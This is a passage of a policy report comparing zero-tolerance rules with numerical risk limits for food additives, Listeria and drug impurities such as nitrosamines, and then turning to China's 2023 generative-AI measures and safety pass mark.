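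Besides Red No. 3, FDA used the clause against several synthetic flavors in 2018, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *FDA bans use of Red No 3 in food and ingested drugs*. In November 2026 it used the clause against methylene chloride in the inks that mark fruits and vegetables, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026). FDA had declined to ban the same solvent from decaffeinated coffee in 1985. Outside groups had petitioned FDA to take each of these actions.

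### The case for the clause

Defenders of the clause can argue that people lose little when it bans a color additive. Peter Lurie, the president of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, told Roll Call that Red No. 3 was "purely cosmetic" and asked FDA, "what took you so long?" Brighter food is a weak reason to accept even a remote possibility of danger to people.

They can also distrust the risk estimates. Scientists extrapolated the risk of one in 19 billion from tumors in animals given huge doses, using assumptions about what happens at small doses. The D.C. Circuit, which accepted the figures for the sake of argument, acknowledged that choosing the assumptions is partly a matter of policy. FDA can apply the clause without this calculation because it only has to establish that the additive causes cancer.

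Small risks also add up, and limiting the risk from each additive doesn't limit the total. In 1984 a National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed a list of 8,627 chemicals used in food. If each had a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, a person who consumed all of them would have a total risk of about 0.9%. That is an extreme case, because most of the chemicals probably don't cause cancer and nobody eats them all.

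It's hard to say how much cancer the clause has prevented. By Merrill's count, FDA had used it only four times to keep a substance out of food as of 1988. Defenders' best example is probably DES, which FDA finally banned from livestock in 1979, citing the clause. By then, doctors knew the drug caused cancer in people. FDA has since used the clause to remove the two cosmetic dyes and the flavors. The ink solvent and Red No. 3 will follow from January 2027, though FDA's evidence suggests that removing Red No. 3 will prevent few cancers, if any.

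The clause may also have discouraged companies from developing carcinogenic additives. FDA rarely received applications for substances already known to cause cancer in animals. But officials said in 1958 and 1960 that such a substance would fail the ordinary safety standard, so the clause doesn't fully explain why applications were rare. The clause may have mattered more later, when FDA became willing to call small cancer risks safe.

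Zimmerman (2026), in *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production*, reports that some consumer groups think the law is still too weak because technicalities could let carcinogens into food. One gap is that the clause bans only additives already found to cause cancer. The National Academy committee found no toxicity information for 46% of the chemicals on its list, and enough for a full assessment of only 5%. Manufacturers have a reason not to test their old additives, since a test could get an additive banned and they can keep selling it until somebody else tests it.

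## What do food processors do under zero tolerance for Listeria?

A company can obey the Delaney Clause by leaving out an ingredient, but it can't keep out *Listeria monocytogenes* that way, because the bacterium gets into food by accident. It is common in soil and water, can survive in a food factory for years, and grows at refrigerator temperatures. The illness it causes, listeriosis, is rare but often fatal. FDA's *Public Meeting on Listeria monocytogenes Prevention* (2026) gives a US total of about 1,250 cases and 170 deaths a year. Pregnant women, newborns, people over 65 and people with weak immune systems face the greatest risk.

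The United States has zero tolerance for Listeria in ready-to-eat food, such as deli meat, soft cheese and ice cream. If a laboratory detects the bacterium in a 25-gram sample, the food is legally "adulterated", and a company that has already shipped it generally has to recall it. The FDA enforces the policy for most foods, and the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) does so for meat and poultry. FSIS also treats meat as adulterated if it has touched a contaminated surface.

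*Alternative approaches to the risk management of Listeria monocytogenes* (Farber, Zwietering and colleagues, 2021) traces FDA's policy to an outbreak in the mid-1980s, when contaminated Mexican-style cheese caused 142 illnesses and 48 deaths. The tests then available for dairy foods could show whether Listeria was present but not how much there was, so the detection limit became the standard. FDA had meant to test ten 25-gram samples, but because of a typing error, the written plan called for only two.

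### What a clean sample leaves open

"Zero" here is a detection limit of one bacterium in 25 grams, or 0.04 per gram, and it applies only to the sample tested. If a food contains 0.04 bacteria per gram, perfectly mixed, about 37% of 25-gram samples will contain none. Real contamination is patchier. Assuming a moderately uneven spread, Farber and colleagues calculate that FDA's two samples have a 95% chance of detecting Listeria in a batch only if the batch averages at least 0.68 bacteria per gram, 17 times the nominal limit.

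Often only a few packages in a lot are contaminated. If a share p of the packages is contaminated, an inspector who tests n of them will miss the contamination with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for tests of a chatbot. The table shows the chance that the inspector finds at least one contaminated package.

| Share of packages contaminated | 2 samples | 5 samples | 60 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
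| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 6% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 45% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 99.8% |

If 1% of the packages are contaminated, testing five will miss the contamination about 95% of the time, and testing sixty will miss it more than half the time. An inspector would need to test about 300 packages for a 95% chance of finding it, and nobody can sell a package after testing it. So the safety of the food depends mostly on workers finding Listeria in the factory and removing it before it reaches the product.

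### Do companies avoid looking?

Processors look for Listeria by swabbing floors, drains and machines. Swabs from surfaces that touch the food are especially informative, but a positive result there can also cost the company the most. Farber and colleagues argue that zero tolerance provides "a very strong disincentive" to test those surfaces or the finished product. A company that finds the bacterium may have to recall its food, but it will probably never learn of contamination it doesn't test for. An absolute rule gives an AI firm a similar reason to test its own model less thoroughly.

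Earlier FDA draft guidance made this worse. Most species of Listeria are harmless to people, but finding any of them is a useful warning that conditions suit the dangerous one. Quality Assurance Magazine's *The Perplexing Challenge of Lm Control* explains that under that guidance, a company that found any Listeria on a food-contact surface had to identify the species or assume it was the dangerous one, and hold its product in the meantime. An opinion piece in Food Quality & Safety claims that companies ask laboratories to test only for Listeria in general, because a record of the dangerous species could be "devastating". FDA's less strict 2017 draft guidance recommends testing again after a first positive on a contact surface, and taking corrective action if Listeria keeps turning up.

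Farber and colleagues provide no data on how much less companies test. At FDA's public meeting in August 2026, the Cornell food scientist Martin Wiedmann described a small plant that took about 300 environmental samples a year and never found Listeria (Henderson 2026, *FDA's Listeria Prevention Public Meeting*). Researchers then took 50 samples and found three positives. If the plant's swabs had been as likely to find Listeria as the researchers', the chance of all three positives being among the researchers' 50 would have been about 0.3%.

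The plant was evidently swabbing the wrong places, but its staff may have lacked training rather than feared finding Listeria. *Prevalence of Listeria spp. and Listeria monocytogenes in Frozen Food Manufacturing Environments* (Magdovitz, 2020), which surveyed frozen-food companies, is also ambiguous. The companies most often sampled weekly, on surfaces that don't touch food. Fear of a recall would lead them to choose those surfaces, but drains and floors are also sensible places to look for Listeria.

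Some of the people making this argument could also benefit from it. Two of the 2021 review's eleven authors work for trade associations whose members would face fewer recalls under a looser rule. These are the UK's Chilled Food Association and the American Frozen Food Institute (AFFI), and AFFI also gave the project administrative support. Much of the supporting evidence comes from people connected to the review. Wiedmann is one of its authors, and another author supervised Magdovitz's thesis. The Chilled Food Association's *Consequences of Listeria monocytogenes zero tolerance/Not Detected in 25g policy* asserts that it is "standard practice in the USA not to test" contact surfaces for the dangerous species, but gives no figures.

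Other trade sources complain of the opposite. AFFI's *Creating a Science-Based Policy for Listeria* objects that zero tolerance makes companies focus on testing finished products, which seems to conflict with the claim that it scares them away from such testing. The National Provisioner's *Fight for food safety* includes a complaint that meat plants swab constantly and treat every positive as a crisis, even one from a forklift wheel. An article in the trade magazine Food Safety says Listeria testing is growing faster than perhaps any other kind of microbiological testing.

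Zero tolerance therefore probably affects where companies test and which species they test for more than whether they test. This is still a serious problem if they avoid testing the surfaces that contaminate the food.

### How meat inspectors rewarded better controls

FSIS kept zero tolerance but gave meat plants a reason to do more than clean. In 2002 an outbreak linked to turkey deli meat made 54 people ill and killed eight, and two processing plants recalled more than 30 million pounds of food. After this and similar outbreaks, FSIS issued its Listeria Rule, which lets a plant choose among three ways of protecting food that could pick up Listeria after cooking:

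- The plant kills bacteria on the finished product, for instance with hot water or high pressure, and also uses an ingredient or process that stops Listeria from growing. FSIS tests these plants least.
- The plant takes only one of those two measures, and FSIS tests it more.
- The plant relies on sanitation alone, and FSIS tests it most.

Plants may also monitor their equipment for Listeria without identifying the species. Since February 2013, according to an FSIS directive (2020), plants have had to hold any product the agency tests until the results arrive. If a result is positive, the plant loses a batch that is still in storage, which is much less damaging than a recall.

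In FSIS's own tests, the share of samples with the dangerous species fell from 0.76% in 2003 to under 0.2% in 2017. This is fairly good evidence that meat became cleaner, because a plant couldn't lower the figure by doing less testing of its own. It is weaker evidence that the three options caused the improvement. *Survey for Listeria monocytogenes in and on Ready-to-Eat Foods from Retail Establishments* (Luchansky, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found the bacterium in 102 of 27,389 samples from US stores. Compared with surveys a decade earlier, the share of positives had fallen in deli meat, but it had also fallen in smoked seafood and soft cheese, which FDA regulates without a similar scheme. The sharpest drop in US illness, from 0.53 cases per 100,000 people in 1998 to 0.25 in 2001, came before the outbreak that helped prompt the rule.

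The system also failed to prevent a deadly 2024 outbreak from deli meat made by Boar's Head, a major US brand. Marler (2026), a lawyer who represents food poisoning victims, lists FSIS's responses in *FDA Is Hosting a Listeria Meeting*. The agency began testing for all Listeria species as an early warning, had inspectors check risk factors at ready-to-eat plants every week, and prioritized in-depth assessments of plants that rely on sanitation alone. It also reopened the Listeria Rule for review. A plant could legally choose the weakest of the three options, and testing a few samples more often is a poor substitute for killing the bacteria.

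### A limit of 100 per gram

Canada and the European Union allow up to 100 Listeria bacteria per gram in ready-to-eat foods that are frozen, or that are too acidic or dry for the bacteria to grow. Allowing this amount greatly affects how many foods break the rules. In an older US survey described by the trade magazine Food Engineering, 82 samples contained Listeria, but only eight had more than 100 bacteria per gram.

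The case for the limit is that small doses rarely make anyone ill. In *Listeria monocytogenes contamination of ready-to-eat foods and the risk for human health*, Ricci, Allende and colleagues (2018) estimated for the EU's food safety authority that 92% of invasive cases, the severe kind in which the infection spreads through the body, come from servings with more than 100,000 bacteria. That is more than 2,000 per gram in a 50-gram serving. The model behind the estimate covers only fish, meat and cheese, and scientists are unsure how the risk changes with the dose.

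An FDA model presented at the 2026 meeting supports the same conclusion. In the model, 99.96% of contaminated servings had 10,000 bacteria or fewer, but these caused only about 3.5% of US cases. At 1,250 cases a year, that is still about 44 people.

Growth matters so much because a trace of Listeria can become a large dose before anyone eats the food. At one bacterium per 25 grams, Listeria has to double about 16 times to reach 2,000 per gram. It can't multiply in frozen ice cream, but it may reach that level in sliced turkey refrigerated for weeks. Farber and colleagues cite risk assessments in which preventing growth cuts the risk of illness by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A rule that treats every detection alike doesn't reward a company for changing a recipe so that Listeria can't grow.

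FDA tried to create that reward. Its *Draft Compliance Policy Guide Sec. 555.320 Listeria monocytogenes* (2008) proposed the limit of 100 per gram only for foods in which Listeria doesn't grow. FDA never finalized the draft, and it dropped the proposed limit in January 2017.

The EU has become stricter about foods in which Listeria can grow. Producers already had to show that such food had no detectable Listeria in 25 grams before it left their control. But no criterion applied afterward, even if the producer couldn't guarantee that the level would stay below 100 per gram, according to the farming news site 3tres3. Since July 2026, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/2895* (2024) has required Listeria to be undetectable in 25 grams throughout the food's shelf life, unless the producer can show the authorities that it will never exceed 100 per gram. *Listeria monocytogenes in Ready-to-Eat Foods*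 (D'Ambrosio, Schirone and Paparella, 2026) explains that producers can supply this evidence with challenge tests, in which a laboratory deliberately contaminates the food with Listeria and monitors it during storage.

For these riskier foods, the European criterion is stricter than American zero tolerance because it requires five clean samples instead of two. Farber and colleagues calculate that five samples reliably detect contamination in a lot averaging 0.10 bacteria per gram, while FDA's two samples reliably detect it only when the average is at least 0.68.

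A lower limit does have some value. *Listeria monocytogenes* (d'Ovidio, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) describes an international risk assessment that compared limits of 0.04 and 100 per gram. If every producer complied, the assessment predicted few cases under either limit, though ten times as many under the higher one. Most of the illness came from food that exceeded both limits, so catching the worst violations would prevent more illness than lowering the limit.

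### Why a plan that allows a positive can be stricter

In a two-class sampling plan, each sample is either acceptable or not. FDA takes two samples and rejects the lot if either contains Listeria. A three-class plan adds a middle category for slightly contaminated samples. Farber and colleagues propose such a plan for foods that don't support Listeria growth. An inspector would take four 25-gram samples and pass the lot only if no more than one contained Listeria, at a level of no more than 100 per gram.

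Suppose each sample has a chance q of containing detectable Listeria. FDA's plan accepts the lot with probability (1 − q)². If all the contamination is light, the three-class plan accepts it with probability

(1 − q)⁴ + 4q(1 − q)³,

where the first term is the chance of four clean samples and the second is the chance of exactly one positive. If all the contamination is heavy, meaning above 100 per gram, the second term disappears.

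| Chance that a sample is positive | FDA's plan rejects | Three-class plan rejects, light contamination | Three-class plan rejects, heavy contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.06% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 75% | 69% | 94% |
| 80% | 96% | 97% | 99.8% |

The three-class plan is stricter about heavy contamination, even when it is rare. It is stricter about light contamination only if more than two-thirds of samples would test positive, a rate that suggests a problem throughout the factory. It is more lenient about scattered traces, which are the least dangerous.

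This comparison slightly favors the three-class plan, which gets twice as many samples. Four samples with no positives allowed would be stricter still. The argument for the three-class plan depends on companies agreeing to test more once a single trace no longer means a recall. Henderson reports that Donald Schaffner, a Rutgers food scientist and another of the review's authors, suggested at the 2026 meeting that companies might test more, and clean up sooner, if a trace of Listeria carried no penalty. He and his coauthors think industry "would likely be willing" to test more often. A regulator could instead require the extra samples in exchange for tolerating a trace. The plan would also warn a company of trouble before it had to destroy any food, though laboratories would have to count bacteria as well as detect them.

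### Lightly contaminated ice cream

The best argument against a limit of 100 Listeria per gram comes from an outbreak that US authorities traced to ice cream in 2015. FDA and its partners tested 2,320 samples from a Texas factory and found Listeria in 99% of them, at an average of fewer than four bacteria per gram. Only four samples had more than 100. A European inspector who tested five samples against the 100-per-gram limit for frozen food would have passed this ice cream about 99% of the time. Yet five patients at one Kansas hospital developed listeriosis. Investigators could establish what four of them had consumed, and all four had drunk milkshakes made with the ice cream.

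Farber and colleagues suspect that the bacteria multiplied in the milkshakes or the machine, although inspectors found no problem with the machine. *Infectious Dose of Listeria monocytogenes in Outbreak Linked to Ice Cream* (2016) concludes that the patients probably did not swallow large doses, unless preparing the milkshakes added contamination. It also reports no cases among the wider public, although the factory's products were widely distributed. An estimate presented at FDA's 2026 meeting was that about 15 million servings were contaminated. The risk per serving was evidently tiny for most people but serious for patients already very ill. The outbreak was one of FDA's reasons for dropping its proposed limit in 2017.

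FDA's *Key Questions for 2026 Listeria monocytogenes Public Meeting and Docket* refers to several recent outbreaks linked to ice cream. In Europe, frozen corn and other vegetables from a Hungarian factory caused 47 known illnesses between 2015 and 2018. Many of the contaminated samples had between 10 and 100 bacteria per gram, which was within the limit. Some patients had eaten the vegetables thawed but uncooked, so the bacteria may have had time to grow.

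These outbreaks count more against a simple limit than against a three-class plan. The three-class plan would have rejected the Texas ice cream almost every time, because 99% of samples were positive. A regulator could also keep zero tolerance for food that goes to hospitals, much as the EU does for infant food and food for special medical purposes.

### Illness rates on both sides of the Atlantic

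The EU now has more listeriosis per person than the United States. D'Ambrosio and colleagues report 3,041 confirmed EU cases in 2024, or 0.69 per 100,000 people. The United States has about 1,250 cases a year, or roughly 0.37 per 100,000. Supporters of zero tolerance could reasonably cite this gap, but it is hard to say how much of it the policy explains.

Countries with the same rules have had quite different rates of listeriosis. The UK and France both applied the EU's criteria between 2007 and 2018, but the UK's rate was similar to the US one, while France's was higher and rising. The Government of Canada's *Policy on Listeria monocytogenes in ready-to-eat foods (2023)* describes Canadian, American and European rates as comparable, though its figures come from different years and the American one excludes pregnancy-related cases. Countries also differ in what people eat, how well doctors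 detect the disease and how many residents are old or ill.

An aging population can also hide progress against Listeria. The US listeriosis rate has been roughly flat for two decades while the population has grown older, and FDA researchers estimate that exposure to Listeria must have fallen by about 16% to keep the rate flat. In the EU, Ricci and colleagues thought the growing number of elderly and vulnerable people was a likely reason for the rise in cases and that better surveillance might have contributed.

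Both systems also require Listeria to be undetectable in most foods that allow it to grow, and those foods cause most of the illness. The American rule is much stricter only for foods such as ice cream and frozen vegetables, which account for too few cases to explain a gap of this size.

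## How do drug regulators limit harms they cannot remove?

Listeria has no benefit in food, so a food regulator can reasonably aim to eliminate it. A medicine's side effects are harder to eliminate because they often come from the same molecule that treats the disease. A law that permitted no harm from medicines would ban almost all of them. Drug regulators instead judge whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will take it. They may approve a drug that makes people violently sick if it treats advanced cancer, but they would never approve it for hay fever.

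Microbes and carcinogens that get into medicines by accident don't help patients, but manufacturers can't remove every trace of them, so regulators set numerical limits on them.

### What 1,500 patients can't reveal

A company must test a new drug on people before selling it. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline from an international body that sets common standards for drug regulators, describes how many people are enough. It covers drugs that patients take for more than six months to treat conditions that aren't life-threatening. About 1,500 people normally take such a drug before approval, including 300 to 600 who take it for six months and at least 100 who take it for a year.

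If none of those 100 patients has a serious side effect, the yearly rate is probably no higher than 3%, by the rule of three. That is only limited reassurance, because a drug that seriously harmed 3% of its users every year would be a disaster. ICH chose 100 partly for practical reasons and partly because most side effects first appear within a few months.

The table shows how likely a trial is to include at least one case of a side effect. The third column is for side effects that take about a year to appear.

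| How often the side effect occurs | Chance of a case among 1,500 patients | Chance of a case among 100 patients | Cases among a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 1% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 10 |

A single case of illness in a trial rarely shows that the drug caused it, because patients also fall ill for other reasons. ICH accepts this and does not expect trials to characterize side effects that occur in fewer than one in 1,000 patients. Regulators therefore approve drugs knowing that some will have rare side effects nobody has discovered.

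The numbers also depend on what the drug is for. Companies may need to test more people if the benefit is small or reaches only a few of those who take the drug, as with some preventive drugs for healthy people. They may test fewer if the disease is rare.

### Watching a drug after approval

Regulators try to find rare side effects after a drug goes on sale. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected cases, and regulators look for patterns. ICH's guideline lets Japan accept as few as 500 trial patients because Japan requires this kind of surveillance.

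When a new danger emerges, the regulator can add a warning to the label, restrict who may take the drug, or withdraw it. In 2008, for example, the FDA required ciprofloxacin and related antibiotics to carry its most prominent type of warning, about ruptured tendons. Doctors could still prescribe the drugs, but they knew which patients to be careful with.

Surveillance works best for unusual injuries. If a drug makes heart attacks somewhat more common, individual reports won't reveal much, because many older patients would have had heart attacks anyway. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it.

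A company that reports a new side effect usually keeps its approval, though it may lose sales or face lawsuits. So it has less reason to avoid looking for harms than a company under a rule that allows none.

### How "sterile" became a number

The label "sterile" allows a small chance of contamination, and the limit on that chance is called the sterility assurance level. Under CEN's *Sterilization of medical devices* (2024), a European standard, a manufacturer may label a device sterilized in its final packaging "sterile" only if the chance that a living microbe remains on or in it is at most one in a million. GMP Publishing's *Sterilisation processes* gives the same figure in its definition of this kind of sterilization, and calls it a "theoretical probability". A factory that makes 10 million syringes a year could comply even if about ten of them carried a surviving microbe.

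Nobody could confirm such a low rate by testing finished products. Suppose 1% of the units in a batch are contaminated, which is 10,000 times the permitted rate, and a laboratory tests 20 of them. The chance that all 20 are clean is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so this terrible batch passes 82% of the time. To support a rate of one in a million, the laboratory would need about 3 million clean units, and the test destroys every unit it uses. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) states the problem bluntly in its sterilization guideline: sterility "cannot be assured by testing" (EMA's *Guideline on the sterilisation of the medicinal product* (2018)).

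Manufacturers instead validate the process, which means showing that it kills microbes reliably enough. Heat kills a roughly constant share of microbes each minute. If D is the number of minutes needed to kill 90% of them, and a unit starts with N₀ microbes, the average number left after t minutes is

N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D).

Suppose a unit starts with 100 microbes and D is 1.5 minutes. After 3 minutes, an average of one microbe per unit survives. After 12 minutes, the average is one per million units.

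To check the calculation, a manufacturer places very heat-resistant spores in the parts of the sterilizer that are hardest to heat and confirms that they die. It also has to prevent simpler mistakes. The measures in *Guidance on Parametric Release*, from PIC/S, an international group of drug inspectorates, include keeping sterile and non-sterile products apart, training staff and controlling changes to the process. Parametric release means shipping a batch based on its process records, without testing the finished product for sterility.

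The one-in-a-million figure depends on its assumptions, and it excludes microbes that enter later if the package leaks. Heat would ruin some medicines, including many protein drugs, so manufacturers filter them and fill the containers in very clean rooms. EMA prefers sterilization in the final container where possible, partly because it allows a reliable sterility assurance level. The evidence for sterility may therefore differ considerably between two vials labeled "sterile."

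### A carcinogen in blood-pressure pills

In June 2018 a manufacturer reported that its valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, contained NDMA, which causes cancer in animals and probably in people. NDMA is a nitrosamine, a type of chemical also found in some foods and drinks. EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) traces the contamination to a manufacturing step that used sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover chemical. A solvent had partly broken down into dimethylamine, which can react with nitrite to form NDMA.

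Regulators soon found nitrosamines in several related drugs. Companies recalled the affected batches, which caused critical shortages in Europe and some shortages in the United States. The Delaney Clause doesn't cover impurities in human medicines, so the FDA could set a limit above zero.

FDA's *Control of Nitrosamine Impurities in Human Drugs* (2024) shows how it calculates one. The acceptable intake is the daily amount that would give a person about a one-in-100,000 extra risk of cancer after 70 years. The calculation starts from the dose that causes tumors in half of the laboratory animals, called the TD50. A risk of one in two is 50,000 times as high as one in 100,000, so FDA divides the dose by 50,000. It then multiplies by 50 kilograms, the assumed weight of a patient:

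acceptable intake = TD50 × 50 / 50,000.

For NDMA in rats, the TD50 is 0.0959 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, which gives a limit of 0.0000959 milligrams, or about 96 nanograms, a day. The mouse data would give a limit of about 189 nanograms, but FDA uses the stricter figure. FDA also assumes that the risk falls in proportion to the dose at all lower doses.

Laboratories measure concentration, so a company divides the acceptable daily intake by its drug's largest daily dose to get a concentration limit. For a drug with a maximum dose of 300 milligrams a day, an acceptable intake of 96 nanograms a day gives a limit of 0.32 parts per million.

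The limit also determines how sensitive the laboratory's equipment has to be. Under EMA's *Questions and answers for marketing authorisation holders/applicants on the CHMP Opinion* (2025), a method for routine testing must be able to measure amounts as small as the limit. Both agencies treat anything up to about a tenth of the limit as negligible. Unlike with hormone residues in beef, a more sensitive instrument therefore doesn't make a legal pill illegal.

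EMA says that even a company that meets the limit should reduce nitrosamines "as much as possible". This goal resembles EPA's zero goals for drinking water, except that companies have a duty, though a vague one, to pursue it.

Small risks can add up within one pill, so both agencies also limit the total. Under one method, a company expresses the amount of each nitrosamine as a percentage of its own limit, and the percentages may not add up to more than 100%. FDA gives the example of a drug with three nitrosamines at 45%, 43% and 16% of their limits after three months in storage. The drug fails because the total is 104%, even though each nitrosamine is within its own limit.

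### What happened to the other drugs

FDA responded differently to each new discovery, depending on how much of the impurity it found and how badly patients needed the drug:

- **Metformin**, for diabetes, contained NDMA in some early samples, but below the limit. When later tests found too much in certain lots of an extended-release version, FDA asked for a recall of those lots only.
- **Ranitidine**, the heartburn drug sold as Zantac, could form more NDMA while it sat on a shelf. FDA asked companies to take all of it off the US market in April 2020, and the EU suspended it the same year.
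- **Rifampin and rifapentine**, which treat tuberculosis, contained other nitrosamines. FDA let companies keep selling them while they worked on the problem, because a shortage would have left patients without necessary drugs.
- **Varenicline**, which helps people stop smoking, exceeded its limit in 2021. Companies recalled some batches, and FDA temporarily allowed a higher amount. Within about a month, manufacturers had brought the level back under the original limit.

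An absolute rule would have treated all of these alike, and would have removed the metformin that was within the limit.

FDA still uses temporary limits, which it calls interim limits, to prevent shortages. FDA's *CDER Nitrosamine Impurity Acceptable Intake Limits* lists nine of them, in a table dated February 2026. Some are far above the permanent limits:

| Drug | Permanent limit (nanograms a day) | Interim limit (nanograms a day) | Ratio |
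|---|---|---|---|
| Protriptyline | 26.5 | 3,000 | 113 |
| Fluoxetine | 100 | 7,200 | 72 |
| Ciprofloxacin | 1,500 | 12,000 | 8 |
| Rifampin | 400 | 3,000 | 7.5 |
| Sertraline | 100 | 600 | 6 |

If cancer risk is proportional to the total amount swallowed, taking the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) at the interim limit for one year carries about as much risk as taking it at the permanent limit for 70 years. That seems acceptable for a year, but many people take antidepressants for much longer. FDA tells companies that interim limits are not a permanent solution. Eight of the nine interim limits were due for reassessment by August 2026, and *FDA Recent Updates to the Recommended Interim Acceptable Intake (AI) Limits*, by the testing company Emery Pharma, reports that FDA kept the limit for rifampin.

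EMA sets temporary limits with a formula. While a company fixes its product, the limit is 13.3 times the permanent one if patients take the drug for up to a year, or 6.7 times if they take it for longer. In most cases the total can't exceed 1,500 nanograms a day, and the company has three years to finish the fix, counted from the date EMA first published the permanent limit. EMA chose these factors to keep the extra cancer risk during the repair period below one in 100,000. It can make case-by-case exceptions for drugs that patients can't do without.

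### Limits for chemicals nobody had tested

NDMA was a fairly easy case because scientists had studied it for decades. Companies then found nitrosamines that form from the drug molecule itself, often when it reacts with traces of nitrite in a pill's other ingredients. EMA cites an estimate that about 40% of marketed products may be at risk. Manufacturers can limit the reaction by using ingredients with less nitrite, making the tablet less acidic or adding an antioxidant such as vitamin C. They can't purify a finished tablet, and removing the vulnerable part of the molecule would destroy the drug.

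Most of these new chemicals had never been through a cancer study, so regulators had no TD50 for them. At first they used very low default limits, 18 nanograms a day in Europe and 26.5 in the United States. A nitrosamine can damage DNA only after the body converts it into a more reactive form. In 2023 regulators introduced five potency categories based on how easily a chemical's structure is likely to allow that conversion.

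| Category | Limit (nanograms a day) | Example of a drug that could form such a nitrosamine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 (EMA) or 26.5 (FDA) | Nortriptyline |
| 2 | 100 | Sertraline |
| 3 | 400 | Varenicline |
| 4 | 1,500 | Ciprofloxacin |
| 5 | 1,500 | Amlodipine |

A company can argue for a higher limit if laboratory tests show that its nitrosamine doesn't cause mutations.

Even with these limits, the cleanup is unfinished. The FDA asked companies to complete testing and submit the necessary changes by August 1, 2025. In June of that year, it acknowledged that some companies could not meet the deadline and said it would accept progress reports. Later in August, it warned that nitrosamines might be getting into drugs from infusion bags, according to Lachman Consultants' *FDA Notes the Emergence of a New Nitrosamine Impurity Issue* (2025). An international working group is drafting common rules,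 with a target date of May 2028.

### Too lax or too strict?

Someone who prefers absolute rules could fairly object that one in 100,000 is ten times the risk FDA considered trivial in lipstick dyes. By this calculation, if a million people took a drug at the limit for life, there would be ten extra cancers. The limit applies to each product separately, so a patient who takes five drugs could have five times the risk. Patients also get no benefit from the nitrosamine itself. Regulators accept more risk here than in a dye because patients benefit from the drug that contains it, but that doesn't excuse a company that could cheaply make a cleaner pill.

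More evidence suggests that some limits were too strict. *Revisiting the Landscape of Potential Small and Drug Substance Related Nitrosamines* (2023) re-examined thousands of nitrosamines that drugs and their impurities could theoretically form. Most of those that come from secondary amines, a common type of chemical group, fall into categories 4 and 5, which have a limit of 1,500 nanograms, at least 56 times the old defaults. A pill containing 200 nanograms of one of these would have far exceeded the limit before 2023 but would be well within the new one. EMA also significantly raised its limits for three smaller nitrosamines, including one found in the blood-pressure drugs, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*. The new limits are still partly guesswork because they are based on chemical structure, not on cancer studies of each substance.

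Strict enforcement can also hurt patients by leaving them without medicine, because untreated high blood pressure is much more dangerous than a trace of NDMA. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Softens August 2025 NDSRI Deadline*, written from a law firm's perspective, argues that immediate enforcement could have removed many generic drugs for "little public benefit". EMA agrees that the cancer risk at the levels found in medicines is very low. It also reports that critical shortages were rare after the first recalls, which suggests that flexible deadlines worked.

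### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI regulators could copy parts of this system, such as temporary limits and surveillance after release, but its numerical thresholds would be much harder to copy. NDMA is the same molecule in every laboratory. Chemists have sometimes mistaken a common solvent for it, but they can check a suspicious result with a second method. Graders of AI answers have no reference sample of a harmful one, and two careful graders may disagree about the same reply.

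The risk from a harmful answer also depends on who receives it, rather than on a dose. Doubling the amount of NDMA roughly doubles the estimated risk for anyone who swallows it, but the same bomb-making instructions may do no harm when a curious student reads them and may help a terrorist kill people. People who attack chatbots also adapt, whereas microbes in a hot sterilizer die at a predictable rate.

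AI firms have some advantages over drug companies. They can run millions of tests before release, while a drug company may have 1,500 patients to test on, and they can update a chatbot in days, while reformulating a pill can take years. But the NDMA limit is based on a study of 4,080 rats that linked measured doses to tumors, and nobody has comparable data linking a chatbot's rate of harmful answers to the number of people hurt.

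## How did China turn a ban on prohibited content into a pass mark?

China has set numerical limits for chatbots without that kind of data. In April 2023, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), proposed an absolute rule on what generative AI could write. The final version, issued three months later, relaxed some duties and kept others absolute. Since November 2025, a national standard has let a model pass the main safety test even if 10% of its answers contain prohibited content. Firms must still also obey the law, which bans that content entirely.

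### The draft and the final rules

Besides false information, the draft banned pornography, calls to overthrow the socialist system and other listed content. Article 5, in DigiChina's translation, made a company that offered a chatbot responsible "as the producer" of whatever the chatbot wrote. If a prohibited answer was found, the company had three months to retrain the model not to produce such content again.

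The final text is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), which took effect that August.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and similar content | Absolute ban (Article 4) | Absolute ban (Article 4) |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be "true and accurate" (Article 4) | Take effective measures to improve accuracy (Article 4) |
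| Training data | Ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Article 7) | Take effective measures to improve these qualities (Article 7) |
| Discrimination | Take measures to prevent it (Article 4), and never discriminate by a user's race, nationality or sex (Article 12) | Take effective measures to prevent it, with an absolute ban only on ethnic discrimination (Article 4) |
| Other people's health, reputation and privacy | Prevent harm (Article 4) | Do no harm (Article 4) |
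| Responsibility for output | The provider answers as its producer (Article 5) | The provider answers as a producer of online content (Article 9) |
| After a violation | Retrain the model within three months (Article 15) | Stop and remove the content, retrain the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline (Article 14) |
| Penalties | Other laws apply, and otherwise fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan or a shutdown (Article 20) | Other laws apply, and otherwise warnings or a suspension (Article 21) |

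The duties about truth changed the most. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe this as a shift from judging outcomes to judging conduct. A firm that trains its model on much of the internet can't ensure all the data are true, but it can take measures to improve the data. Sun and Zeng think comments from industry, including Baidu and SenseTime, helped bring about the changes.

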